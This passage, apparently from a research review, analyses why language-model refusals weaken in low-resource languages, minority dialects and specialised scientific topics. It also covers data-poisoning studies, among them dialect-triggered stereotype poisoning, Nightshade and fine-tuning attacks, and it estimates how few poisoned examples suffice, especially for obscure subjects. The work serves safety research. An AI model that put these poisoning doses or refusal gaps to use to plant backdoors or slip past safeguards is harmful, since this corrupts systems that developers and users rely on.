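Aziz and colleagues measured separation with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including several where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts.

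AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas refusal seems to depend on how high they are. In all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average, so fewer of them reached the range where the model usually refuses. The following scores are invented, and the imaginary model refuses any prompt that scores above 10:

| Invented language | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUC | Harmful prompts refused |
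| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well covered | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| Shifted | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8, 11 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 |
| Overlapping | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.63 | 0 of 4 |

In the shifted language, every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, yet the model refuses only one of the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 5 would make it refuse all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. In the overlapping language, the same change would make it refuse only two of the four harmful prompts, along with one harmless prompt.

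The overlapping case resembles an earlier explanation by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025). In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, they found that the harmfulness directions of different languages were roughly parallel, but that harmful and harmless prompts were less distinct outside English. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group.

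Some of their own numbers fit this explanation poorly. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, yet its silhouette score was better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22). The silhouette score uses every dimension of the activations, while AUC uses only the projection onto v. Prompts can line up well along v and still be widely scattered in the other dimensions, so a low silhouette score can occur together with a high AUC.

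Aziz and colleagues show convincingly that many of the failures aren't due to a complete absence of harm information. Their title makes the stronger claim that these are "action failures, not representation failures". This is harder to support, because a weaker or lower score is itself a change in the representation. Also, even if researchers can read harm from the activations, the model may not use that information when it refuses. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal depended on harm in two of four models and on broader moral content in a third. In the fourth, it depended on one of the two, but the evidence didn't show which.

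The choice of harmless prompts is another weakness. The harmful prompts came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so the two sets differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in harm. A model that recognised only the Khmer words for "bomb" and "hack" could separate them fairly well without understanding the requests.

### A refusal mechanism that receives too little signal

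In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) avoided much of this problem by pairing each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of similar length and structure. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages, grouped all 18 languages into four resource tiers, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a model designed for multilingual use. They also tested other ways of disguising a prompt, such as mixing two languages or changing the script.

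Refusals fell unevenly from tier to tier. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and disguise in the second tier (Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese), but in only 31% in the third (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili). Aya's share fell by the same amount, and Qwen's fell from 88% to 50%. Each of these tiers has only four languages, so one unusual language, such as Swahili, can make the drop look steeper. With plain translation into Swahili, Qwen failed to refuse 96% of harmful prompts and Aya 95%. Aziz and colleagues also found an uneven decline, of 9 points from the high to the medium tier and 35 from the medium to the low.

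Ifebi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' activations in each language to detect harmful requests. Its AUC was at least 0.85 for the first three tiers, even in third-tier languages where the models usually complied. They conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact but isn't triggered, because the harm signal adds too little along the direction associated with refusal. They found no case where the harm signal was strong enough but something later suppressed the refusal.

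In the lowest tier, by contrast, the classifier's AUC for Yoruba and Zulu approached chance in the later layers of all three models. In Guaraní, harmful and harmless prompts hardly formed separate groups at any layer. The models seem to lose the harm signal itself in these languages, so strengthening the link between recognition and refusal would probably help little.

This evidence for two kinds of failure is correlational. The researchers chose the 0.95 threshold for "untriggered" and did not change the activations to see whether a stronger signal would produce refusals. Their geometric explanation is also incomplete. In the lowest tier, the harm-related activations were at nearly 90 degrees to the English ones, which means almost no overlap. But the angle was already 40 to 65 degrees in well-covered languages such as Spanish and German, where the models usually refused.

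### Doubts about whether safety representations transfer

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from tests in Twi, Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and then wrote versions that sounded more natural in their own culture. The researchers calculated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English, r_en, and in each African language, r_L. They then measured how much of the English difference reappeared:

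retained component = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

A value of 100% would mean that harm moves the activations as far along the English direction in another language as it does in English. For Mistral, Llama and Qwen, nearly every value was below 10%, and several were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. This is the product of two numbers: the Swahili difference was about 59% as long as the English one, and the cosine similarity between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) was 0.46.

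These numbers may reflect differences between datasets rather than a missing harm signal. The harmless English prompts came from a safety dataset, the harmless Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences, and those in the other three languages from instruction datasets. Subtracting harmless from harmful prompts therefore also captures differences in source, which vary by language and could hide any shared harm signal.

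The dataset differences could also explain why the literal and the culturally adapted prompts looked so alike, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. The researchers subtracted the same harmless average from both, so anything unusual about the harmless prompts would appear in both results.

The researchers also cite a Swahili answer from Mistral as a case where a model clearly understood a harmful request and complied. But in their note beside the example, they describe the model's understanding of one version as limited and say it failed to understand the other. The answer may show poor comprehension rather than a failure to refuse a request the model understood.

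### Methods explain most of the disagreement

Aziz and colleagues and the study of the four African languages both tested Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One found that harmful prompts scored higher than harmless ones in these languages. The other found negative retained components for Amharic in both models and for Swahili in Qwen, which means that harmful prompts scored lower on average. The languages and models are the same, so the methods must account for most of this contradiction:

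| Study | Harmless prompts | Where the comparison comes from | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aziz and colleagues | The same everyday instructions, translated | One direction from ten high-resource languages | 10 in Llama, 15 in Qwen |
| Ifebi and colleagues | A matched partner for each harmful prompt | A separate classifier for each language | All layers |
| *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* | A different source for English than for each African language | A direction from English alone | Mainly 16 |

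For Qwen, the first and third studies used almost the same layers, so the harmless prompts are the more likely cause. For Llama, the layer may matter too. Ivanova shows that it can matter a lot in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer that worked best for English. Similarity to the English direction was strongest in much later layers for Bashkir and in earlier ones for Tajik, so a test at a single layer could miss a signal at other layers.

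The results for Yoruba also probably depend on method. Aziz and colleagues could still separate harmful from harmless prompts in Yoruba, while the classifier in *Minionese* did little better than chance in the later layers. *Minionese* used matched pairs of prompts, which remove many of the clues that differences in subject provide, so it is a stricter test of whether a model recognises harm. But the two studies also looked at different layers, and no one has repeated Aziz and colleagues' analysis with the *Minionese* prompts.

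The size of the problem varies by model. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili prompts, compared with 38.6% for Llama and 22.9% for Qwen. The language alone doesn't reliably predict how a model will do. Swahili was the best case for Llama in the study of African languages but an unusually weak one for all three models in *Minionese*. Language matters most at the bottom of the scale, where Guaraní is the clearest example of a nearly absent harm signal.

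### Adding the signal back

If a model recognises harm but the signal is too weak, strengthening the signal should restore refusals. This is a better test than reading the activations because it changes what the model does. Wang and colleagues added the English direction to Gemma's activations, and the model then refused every harmful prompt in most languages. In Yoruba, it still failed to refuse 28% of them, down from 58%.

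Ivanova repeated this with three more languages in Qwen2.5-14B. The failure rate fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, and its harmfulness direction was the closest of the three to the English one. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect on refusals in any language, including the one they came from. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native knowledge of the three languages, so poor Bashkir and Tajik prompts could explain some of the difference.

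Restoring refusals is useful only if the model still answers harmless requests. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) tested this in Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the main Indian languages, by strengthening the harm signal at every step as the model wrote its answer. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random change of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests, so disturbing the model does not alone explain the effect.

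Results from Sarvam-30B also suggest where the signal gets lost. Partway through the network, the harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90, although the English signal was stronger. The model is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token through a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. At that middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. By the last layer, at most two were. This suggests that the model recognises harm in largely the same way across languages but produces the refusal through parts that differ by language, and English safety training may not have reached all of those parts.

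Kompella and Mahajan found the same loss of overlap in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Sarvam AI built its model to work well in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Punjabi and Malayalam, so the findings are good evidence that a model can detect harmful requests in languages it handles well and still comply with them. They are much weaker evidence about languages such as Guaraní or Bashkir.

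Aziz and colleagues found that low-resource languages needed a larger push along the harmfulness direction before refusals peaked, as their explanation predicts. But a larger push was not always enough. They later used a classifier that drew on a few examples from each language to decide which prompts to push, and examined the harmful prompts that the models still did not refuse. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 94% of these as harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% as harmful, but the push did not make the model refuse them.

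Amharic in Qwen was the most extreme case. The classifier recognised 84% of the harmful prompts, but 52% of all harmful prompts still went unrefused after the push, so low scores can't fully explain these failures. Qwen may never have learned to turn the signal into a refusal in Amharic, or its Amharic may be too poor to produce a refusal that a judge would accept.

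## Minority dialects and specialised topics

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request in a language such as Amharic, it is hard to tell whether the cause is poor understanding or missing safety training. The two are easier to separate in English dialects and specialised topics discussed in English, because the model already handles English well and developers do most of their safety training in it. If thin coverage in safety training is enough to weaken refusals, they should also be weaker for dialects and topics that the training rarely includes.

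African American English (also called African American Language or AAVE) is the most studied dialect in this context. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites an estimate that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because quality filters remove it. A language at the lower end of that range would count as low-resource.

Models also understand the dialect less well than standard English. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same exam questions in both varieties. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science, but only from 63.8% to 62.0% on logic problems. A language model had converted the questions into the dialect, and converting them back gave 93.7% equivalence in meaning, so changes to the questions' meaning may explain part of the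 drop.

### Dialect in the reward model

A reward model scores an assistant's answers during fine-tuning. The assistant learns to write whatever scores highly, so it also learns the reward model's mistakes. If harmful answers score higher than refusals when the prompt is in a dialect, training will push the assistant to comply with harmful requests in that dialect.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for such mistakes. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. Removing the programming questions left 1,843 examples in standard English. They converted the prompts and both answers into African American English using grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. A reward model was correct on an example if it scored the preferred answer higher.

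All 17 models were less accurate in the dialect. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the average drop was 4 points, or about 74 more examples in the wrong order. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

Some of the errors would teach an assistant to refuse too little and others to refuse too much. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model preferred the refusal in standard English, but in the dialect it preferred the answer that supplied a PIN. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, another model preferred sympathetic advice in standard English and a flat refusal in the dialect. The 4-point average combines safety with helpfulness, so it doesn't show how much the errors would weaken refusals overall.

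The accuracy test is also somewhat unrealistic, because assistants usually answer in standard English whatever dialect the user writes in. Pairing a dialect prompt with two standard English answers would match real training more closely.

In another test, Mire and colleagues varied the dialect of the answer separately. When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models scored an answer in the same dialect lower than its standard English version. The effect sizes (the average difference relative to its spread) ranged from 0.34 to 0.85. The models also scored standard English answers higher when the prompt was in standard English, so they were not simply rewarding answers that matched the user's dialect or answers that differed from it.

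Some of this penalty may come from awkward conversion, as reviewers rated the converted spelling only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. But these texts were mostly tweets, scored without a prompt, so they are a poor match for the answers that reward models normally score.

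### Too little refusal and too much

Haq and Saldías report a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect reduces refusals to almost nothing. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. All the requests were harmless, so "jailbreak" here does not mean that dialect helped users get harmful answers.

Only the instruction before each opening changed. Three versions, in standard English, introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other three gave no biography and used African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English. Qwen never refused, so all the refusal results come from Gemma. Nearly all of Gemma's refusals were "soft" ones, in which it evaded the task without citing a policy:

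| Version of the instruction | Soft refusals | Approximate share of prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States that the user is Black | 630 | 29% |
| States that the user is White or Singaporean (two versions combined) | 848 | 19% |
| African American English, no biography | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 | 1% |

Prompts written in a dialect led to far fewer refusals than prompts that stated an identity. African American English led to slightly more refusals than plain standard English. Only Singlish led to fewer, and each dialect appeared in just one wording of the instruction, so the wording could explain the difference as easily as the dialect.

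Most of these refusals also had little to do with safety. Only 38 of the 1,743 were outright refusals. The rest included requests for the full prompt, which were reasonable when the model had been given only half a sentence.

The result for stated identity is more convincing. Gemma refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the prompt called the user Black than when it called him White, although only that word differed. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related sensitivity to English identity terms in GPT-5.2, which refused 169 neutral prompts in English, many of them about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili.

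Haq and Saldías also warn that dialect users receive less sanitised answers. Answers to dialect prompts were more negative than answers to standard English prompts, with a difference in probability of 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singlish. These shifts are small, and a blunter answer can be better. In one example, the answers to dialect prompts mentioned a politician's conviction, while those to users with a stated Black or Singaporean identity referred vaguely to legal trouble.

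Fine-tuning a model to reduce bias can leave a gap in refusal rates between dialects. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 11% of prompts in both African American English and standard English when the two appeared together. After fine-tuning, the rates fell to 5.46% for African American English and 2.85% for standard English, making the first almost twice the second. Two other models in the study hardly ever refused.

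There is less evidence on whether dialect weakens refusals of harmful requests. In *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, Xu (2026) tested plain translations of 50 such requests into Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese, and found harmful answers in 0% to 8% of cases, compared with 0% to 2% in English. Since 8% is only four answers, the result is evidence against a large gap, but the test could easily miss a small one. Haq and Saldías leave malicious requests in African American English and Singlish to future work.

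### An attempt to poison a dialect

A dialect can also trigger a backdoor. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned small models on a public set of instructions and answers to which they had added 4 to 200 poisoned examples. Each poisoned example paired a prompt in African American English with an answer expressing a racial stereotype.

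They then gave the models matching prompts in the dialect and in standard English, and scored the answers with Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. The main results are for two sizes of Llama-3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Higher scores mean more toxic answers:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B, dialect | 1B, standard | 3B, dialect | 3B, standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
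| 0 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | about 4,000 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 40 | about 4,000 | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.84 | 11.50 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.10 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

Every dose of poisoned examples raised the 1B model's toxicity on dialect prompts, though four examples raised it only slightly. With 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000 clean ones, the model's toxicity rose about fortyfold in both the dialect and standard English, which is hard to reconcile with Abbas and colleagues' description of standard English as largely unaffected.

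The researchers also conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but the larger model (3B) was more toxic on dialect prompts than its unpoisoned version at only two of the six doses. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones, its toxicity score was 2.43, compared with 66.10 for the smaller model.

Adding clean data had an equally inconsistent effect. With 200 poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 4,000 to 15,000 made the 1B model much more toxic in the dialect and the 3B model much less so. The table gives one score per condition and no estimate of how much scores would vary if the training were repeated, so these swings may be mostly noise. They aren't enough to determine whether the amount of poison needed depends on the amount of clean data.

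Tests on two other models gave mixed results. Mistral-7B's dialect score rose from about 1 to between 5.5 and 20, depending on the dose. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score barely changed except at the largest dose in the larger dataset, where it reached 24.1. The model sometimes answered in Chinese, which lowered its scores.

Because a polite answer can still express a stereotype, Abbas and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the answers against a list of ten stereotypes. It found stereotypes in 72% of the 3B model's answers at the highest poisoning rate. For Qwen, the figure was 34% with four poisoned examples and 38% with 200 in the larger dataset. The audit results for Qwen don't include an unpoisoned model, so much of that 34% may be unrelated to the poison.

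The poisoned models also answered some hostile requests with racial slurs that were not in the poisoned examples, whereas the clean models refused. This suggests that the training weakened refusals in general. But Abbas and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. They describe their clean models as "pretrained", so those models may not have had any extra fine-tuning.

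The experiment shows that a few hundred examples or fewer can sometimes corrupt a small model's answers to dialect prompts. It didn't include models poisoned with the same stereotypes in standard English, so it doesn't show that poisoning a dialect with little training data takes fewer examples than poisoning standard English.

### Refusals on specialised topics

There is even less evidence on rare topics, but one experiment shows that safety training on one kind of harm carries over to another. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a version of Mistral-7B that had been trained only to be helpful and gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 500 safety examples and 500 ordinary ones. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for some copies, and only harassment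 or only illegal acts for others.

Even the least safe of the narrowly trained models gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. The narrow models also became safer on kinds of harm that the researchers had removed from their training data, as one would expect if refusal works mainly through one shared mechanism. They were still less safe than models trained on a broad mixture, so the transfer was incomplete. The removed categories, such as misinformation, are common subjects in pretraining text, so the experiment tests the effect of a shortage of refusals rather than a shortage of text.

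Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SoSBench*, tested specialised knowledge more directly, with 500 hazardous requests in each of six sciences, all in English. GPT-4.1 gave almost no harmful answers on AdvBench, which covers common harms, but violated safety policy in 50.3% of its answers here. The percentage of violations varied widely by subject:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | Psychology | Medicine | Pharmacology |
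| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 33.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4 | 31.4 | 41.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.4 | 34.2 | 46.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14.6 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 25.6 | 28.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 5.6 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 7.2 | 12.6 | 11.2 |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak results in subjects such as pharmacology to thin coverage in earlier safety benchmarks. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how often any subject appeared in training. Developers may also have deliberately made models more willing to answer questions about medicine and pharmacology, because more people have legitimate reasons to ask about them than about physics.

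The contrast with AdvBench has other possible causes. The requests in SoSBench were meant to look innocent to anyone without expertise, so a model could do worse on them because the harm is better hidden, even if the subject is not rare. SoSBench also filtered its requests using the answers of weaker models, and it used a different automated judge from the one behind the AdvBench result.

More training text on a subject does not necessarily make a model safer on that subject either. BioMistral, a model with extra training on biomedical text, violated policy on 90.2% of the biology requests. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such training can erode existing safeguards. This fits the idea of mismatched generalization, in which a model's knowledge grows faster than its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

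Newer models recognise openly harmful technical requests almost perfectly. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), four models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, either blocked or labelled as harmful 1,439 of 1,440 prompts about chemical, biological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Most of these subjects are specialised, but they are also the ones safety teams worry about most. The test asked the models to classify the prompts, so it does not show whether they would have refused to help.

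Models can also be weak on common subjects. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that take spoken requests and reply in text. MiniCPM-o 4.5's rate of unsafe answers was 7.1 points higher for privacy and 8.4 points higher for psychological harm than its overall rate, but 9.2 points lower for physical harm.

### Why topics are harder to compare than languages

A topic's share of a corpus is harder to measure than a language's, because software can usually identify a document's language, but a document can belong to many topics at once. A page about a drug may count as chemistry, medicine, crime or all three, depending on where the researcher draws the boundaries. The effect of topic is also harder to isolate. Researchers can translate a request and keep its content nearly constant, but changing the topic usually changes the severity of the harm and the expertise needed to cause it.

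The scoring formula in Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, a benchmark covering 12 disciplines, makes the problem concrete:

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the hazard, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. E is how usable the answer is and N is how much it adds to public knowledge, both from 1 to 4. Suppose a model fully answers two requests, one about a hazard of severity 5 and one about a hazard of severity 2, with E and N at 4 for both. The first answer scores 5 and the second scores 2, so the model looks more dangerous on the first topic even though it refused neither request.

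Judging the answers is also slow and uncertain. Three doctoral candidates with relevant expertise needed an average of 1.47 hours for each of 173 samples. Their agreement on overall harm was only 0.568, where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.811 for usability and 0.768 for added knowledge when they scored these separately.

A better test of rarity would keep the hazard the same and vary only how common its name is. This is possible because many substances have both a household name and several technical ones. Researchers would also need to check that the model can identify each substance from its rarer names, because a model that can't may fail to refuse for that reason alone.

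## Does scarce clean data lower the poison dose?

The claim about thin regions, where training data is scarce, is that refusals are weaker and that an attacker needs fewer corrupted documents. The second part is simplest to reason about for untriggered poisoning, where false statements about a subject compete with true ones.

### How true and false examples compete

If training documents disagree about the answer to a question, a language model tends to learn each answer in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose m documents give the true answer, d give a false one, and each false document has k times the influence of a true one. The model fits this data best by giving the false answer with probability

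q = kd / (m + kd)

The false answer becomes more likely than the true one once d exceeds m/k. With 1,000 true documents, that takes more than 1,000 false ones if k is 1, and just over 100 if k is 10. In both cases, the dose is proportional to m, so doubling the number of true documents doubles the dose.

Like the local rule in general, the calculation treats each subject in isolation. It also assumes that the model is trained on the true and false documents in the same period, although developers train models in stages.

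### A linear rule in image generators

The most direct test of this rule comes from text-to-image models. *Nightshade* first measured how many images a popular dataset of 600 million captioned images contains for each concept. Over 92% of the nouns in the captions each applied to fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the dataset.

However, a rare word can still have plenty of related clean data. "Neon" appeared in fewer captions than "fantasy" (0.024% versus 0.040%), but it had about 20 times as much clean data when images of closely related concepts were included (0.93% versus 0.047%). In a test on 15 kinds of object, attack success correlated strongly with this broader count and only weakly with the word's own frequency.

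To test the dose, the researchers trained an image generator from scratch on one million captioned images and varied the number of clean images related to the target concept. The attack counted as successful if the model drew something else more than 90% of the time when asked for that concept. The number of poisoned images this took rose linearly with the number of related clean ones, and averaged about 2% of it:

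- 2,260 clean images × 0.02 = about 45 poisoned images
- 100,000 clean images × 0.02 = 2,000 poisoned images

This is good evidence for the local rule because the experiment changed m while keeping the attack and the intended effect fixed. Each poisoned image offset about 50 clean ones, but the researchers had optimised the poisoned images to do this, so the 2% figure does not apply to ordinary mistakes or crude fakes.

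The figure of 45 is probably too low. Concepts in the original training set had an average of 2,260 related clean images, and 50 poisoned images produced a success rate of only 70% to 80%. A straight line that starts above zero might fit the results better than strict proportionality:

dose = a + bm

Here a is the minimum dose the attack needs, and b is the extra dose for each clean example. When the number of clean examples, m, is very small, a makes up most of the dose, so halving the clean data in a region cuts the required dose by less than half.

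### Why continued training weakens the rule

The same paper also has strong evidence against a universal rule of this kind. Before developing the optimised attack, the researchers tried a simpler one on the model they had trained from scratch and on three existing image generators, including Stable Diffusion XL. The existing models had already seen an average of about 986,000 clean images per concept. The researchers then trained them further on 100,000 new images, with the poison mixed in. The results, as scored by an automatic image classifier, were:

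| Model | Related clean images per concept | Poisoned images | Poisoned as a share of clean | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained from scratch | 2,260 | 500 | 22% | 77% |
| Trained from scratch | 2,260 | 1,000 | 44% | 92% |
| Already trained | 986,000 | 750 | 0.08% | 85% |
| Already trained | 986,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | over 90% |

The existing models had seen about 436 times as much clean data per concept as the new model, but an attack that took 1,000 images on the new model also took about 1,000 on the existing ones. If the dose were proportional to all of that data, the attack would have taken about 436,000 images. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but the effect of those differences would have to be enormous to hide a 436-fold increase.

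The likely reason is that continued training adjusts the model's weights using only the new images, while earlier images have an effect only through what the model has already learned. If the new images covered concepts in the same proportions as the old ones, a set of 100,000 would include only about 160 related to a typical target. The poison would then have outnumbered the new clean images related to the target by more than four to one, although it was a tiny fraction of all the model's training data.

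So m probably needs a separate count for each stage of training. A subject with millions of pretraining documents may have only a handful of examples in a later stage, and the pretraining documents may offer little protection against poison added at that later stage. For poison that enters during pretraining, the full number of clean documents matters more.

Training on clean data after the poison doesn't quickly undo the damage either. When the researchers poisoned a model with 500 optimised images and then trained it on 200,000 more clean ones, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. By the same estimate as before, only about 330 of those clean images would have concerned the poisoned concept.

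*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model fine-tuned on users' ratings of its answers. The model gave the answer the attacker wanted 34% of the time without any poison, and 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their percentage. The paper suggests that the ordinary examples didn't cancel the poison because they pushed the model in unrelated directions. This is evidence against the percentage rule, but it doesn't test the local rule because the experiment did not vary the number of true examples on the poisoned subject.

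### Obscure and well-known subjects in language models

In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) compared obscure and well-known subjects directly. They chose ten pairs from the same fields, such as the chipmakers Lattice Semiconductor and Nvidia, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples with false dates, places or names. They then asked the model about the altered facts and measured the added error:

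ΔE = (wrong answers / all answers) − error rate before poisoning

With 200 poisoned examples, the error rate rose by 53.6 percentage points on the obscure subjects and by 34.9 on the well-known ones. This comparison is fairly cautious because it subtracts the original error rate. If the model already got 30% of questions about Lattice wrong, its error rate there could rise by at most 70 points, while its error rate on a subject it knew perfectly could rise by 100.

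Peng and colleagues estimate that an obscure subject took about 40% fewer poisoned examples for the same damage. If a well-known subject took 200, for instance, an obscure one would take about 120. This supports the direction of the claim, but the difference is much smaller than the local rule predicts. Suppose the well-known subject had 100 times as many clean documents. A proportional dose would then be 99% lower for the obscure subject, not 40% lower. To fit a difference of 40%, the dose would have to grow with roughly the ninth root of m:

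dose ∝ m^0.11, since 100^0.11 ≈ 1.67 and 1/1.67 ≈ 0.6

The factor of 100 is only an illustration, because Peng and colleagues did not count documents. They used fame as a loose proxy for rarity and measured it by Google searches and Wikipedia page views. They also poisoned the model during fine-tuning, long after it had been trained on most of the clean documents. As with the existing image generators, those documents may have offered little protection, which could explain why the difference in dose was so small.

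Adding unrelated clean text reduced the damage but did not remove the gap between well-known and obscure subjects. When Peng and colleagues mixed in 99 clean Wikipedia texts for every poisoned one, the added error stayed below 20 points on well-known subjects and below 35 on obscure ones. Unrelated text seems to have protected the model more here than in *LLM Hypnosis*, but much less than the percentage rule predicts. Under that rule, diluting the poison a hundredfold should have almost eliminated its effect.

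### Redundancy and association

Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. First, a model trained on a fact many times may store it in several places, so poison can damage some copies and leave others intact. Second, a well-known company has strong links to its products, founders and competitors, and these may help the model recover the right answer after poison damages the direct link to it.

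One test of redundancy compared large and small models, on the assumption that a large model has more room for spare copies. With 200 poisoned examples, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had more added error than models with 70 or 72 billion, by 37.2% on well-known subjects and 63.6% on obscure ones. Models compressed by their developers were also more vulnerable than the originals, by 17.6% on well-known subjects and 25.5% on obscure ones.

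These results fit the redundancy explanation, but they don't show that spare copies exist. Every compressed model was also smaller than its original, so the second test partly repeats the first. The fine-tuning method may matter too. Peng and colleagues trained a small set of added weights with the same rank (a measure of how complex a change they can make) in every model, so the same training may alter a large model less.

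Gupta and colleagues found the opposite in models that sort text, images or personal records into categories, where larger models were more vulnerable. With twice as many poisoned as clean examples in the target group, the largest models lost between 22% and 89% more accuracy on that group than the smallest ones, depending on the dataset. They attribute this to larger models' ability to memorise the peculiarities of a small group, including false ones. Extra capacity might therefore protect facts a model has already learned well but also make new falsehoods easier to learn.

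The main evidence for association is that damage spreads between well-known subjects. When poisoning raised the error on Nvidia by about 42 points, the error on its competitor AMD rose by about 15, although none of the poison was about AMD. But when the error on an obscure subject rose by about 65 points, the error on related subjects rose by less than 7.5. Poisoning two related well-known subjects together also did 26.1% more damage than poisoning one alone, but Peng and colleagues found no such effect for obscure subjects.

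These tests are reasonable evidence that the model links well-known subjects more closely. They are weaker evidence that the links protect those subjects, because the damage spread along the links. *Nightshade* found a similar spread in image generators. With 100 poisoned images for one concept, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on that concept, 76% on the concepts closest to it and 5% on distant ones.

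A simpler explanation is that the model was less confident about the obscure facts before poisoning. If it gave the right date for Nvidia with 99% confidence and the right date for Lattice with 60%, less poisoned data would be needed to change the Lattice date. Peng and colleagues could have tested this by comparing obscure and well-known facts for which the model had equal confidence. If both kinds were equally easy to change, researchers could predict vulnerability from a model's confidence without counting the documents about each fact.

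### Group size in classifiers

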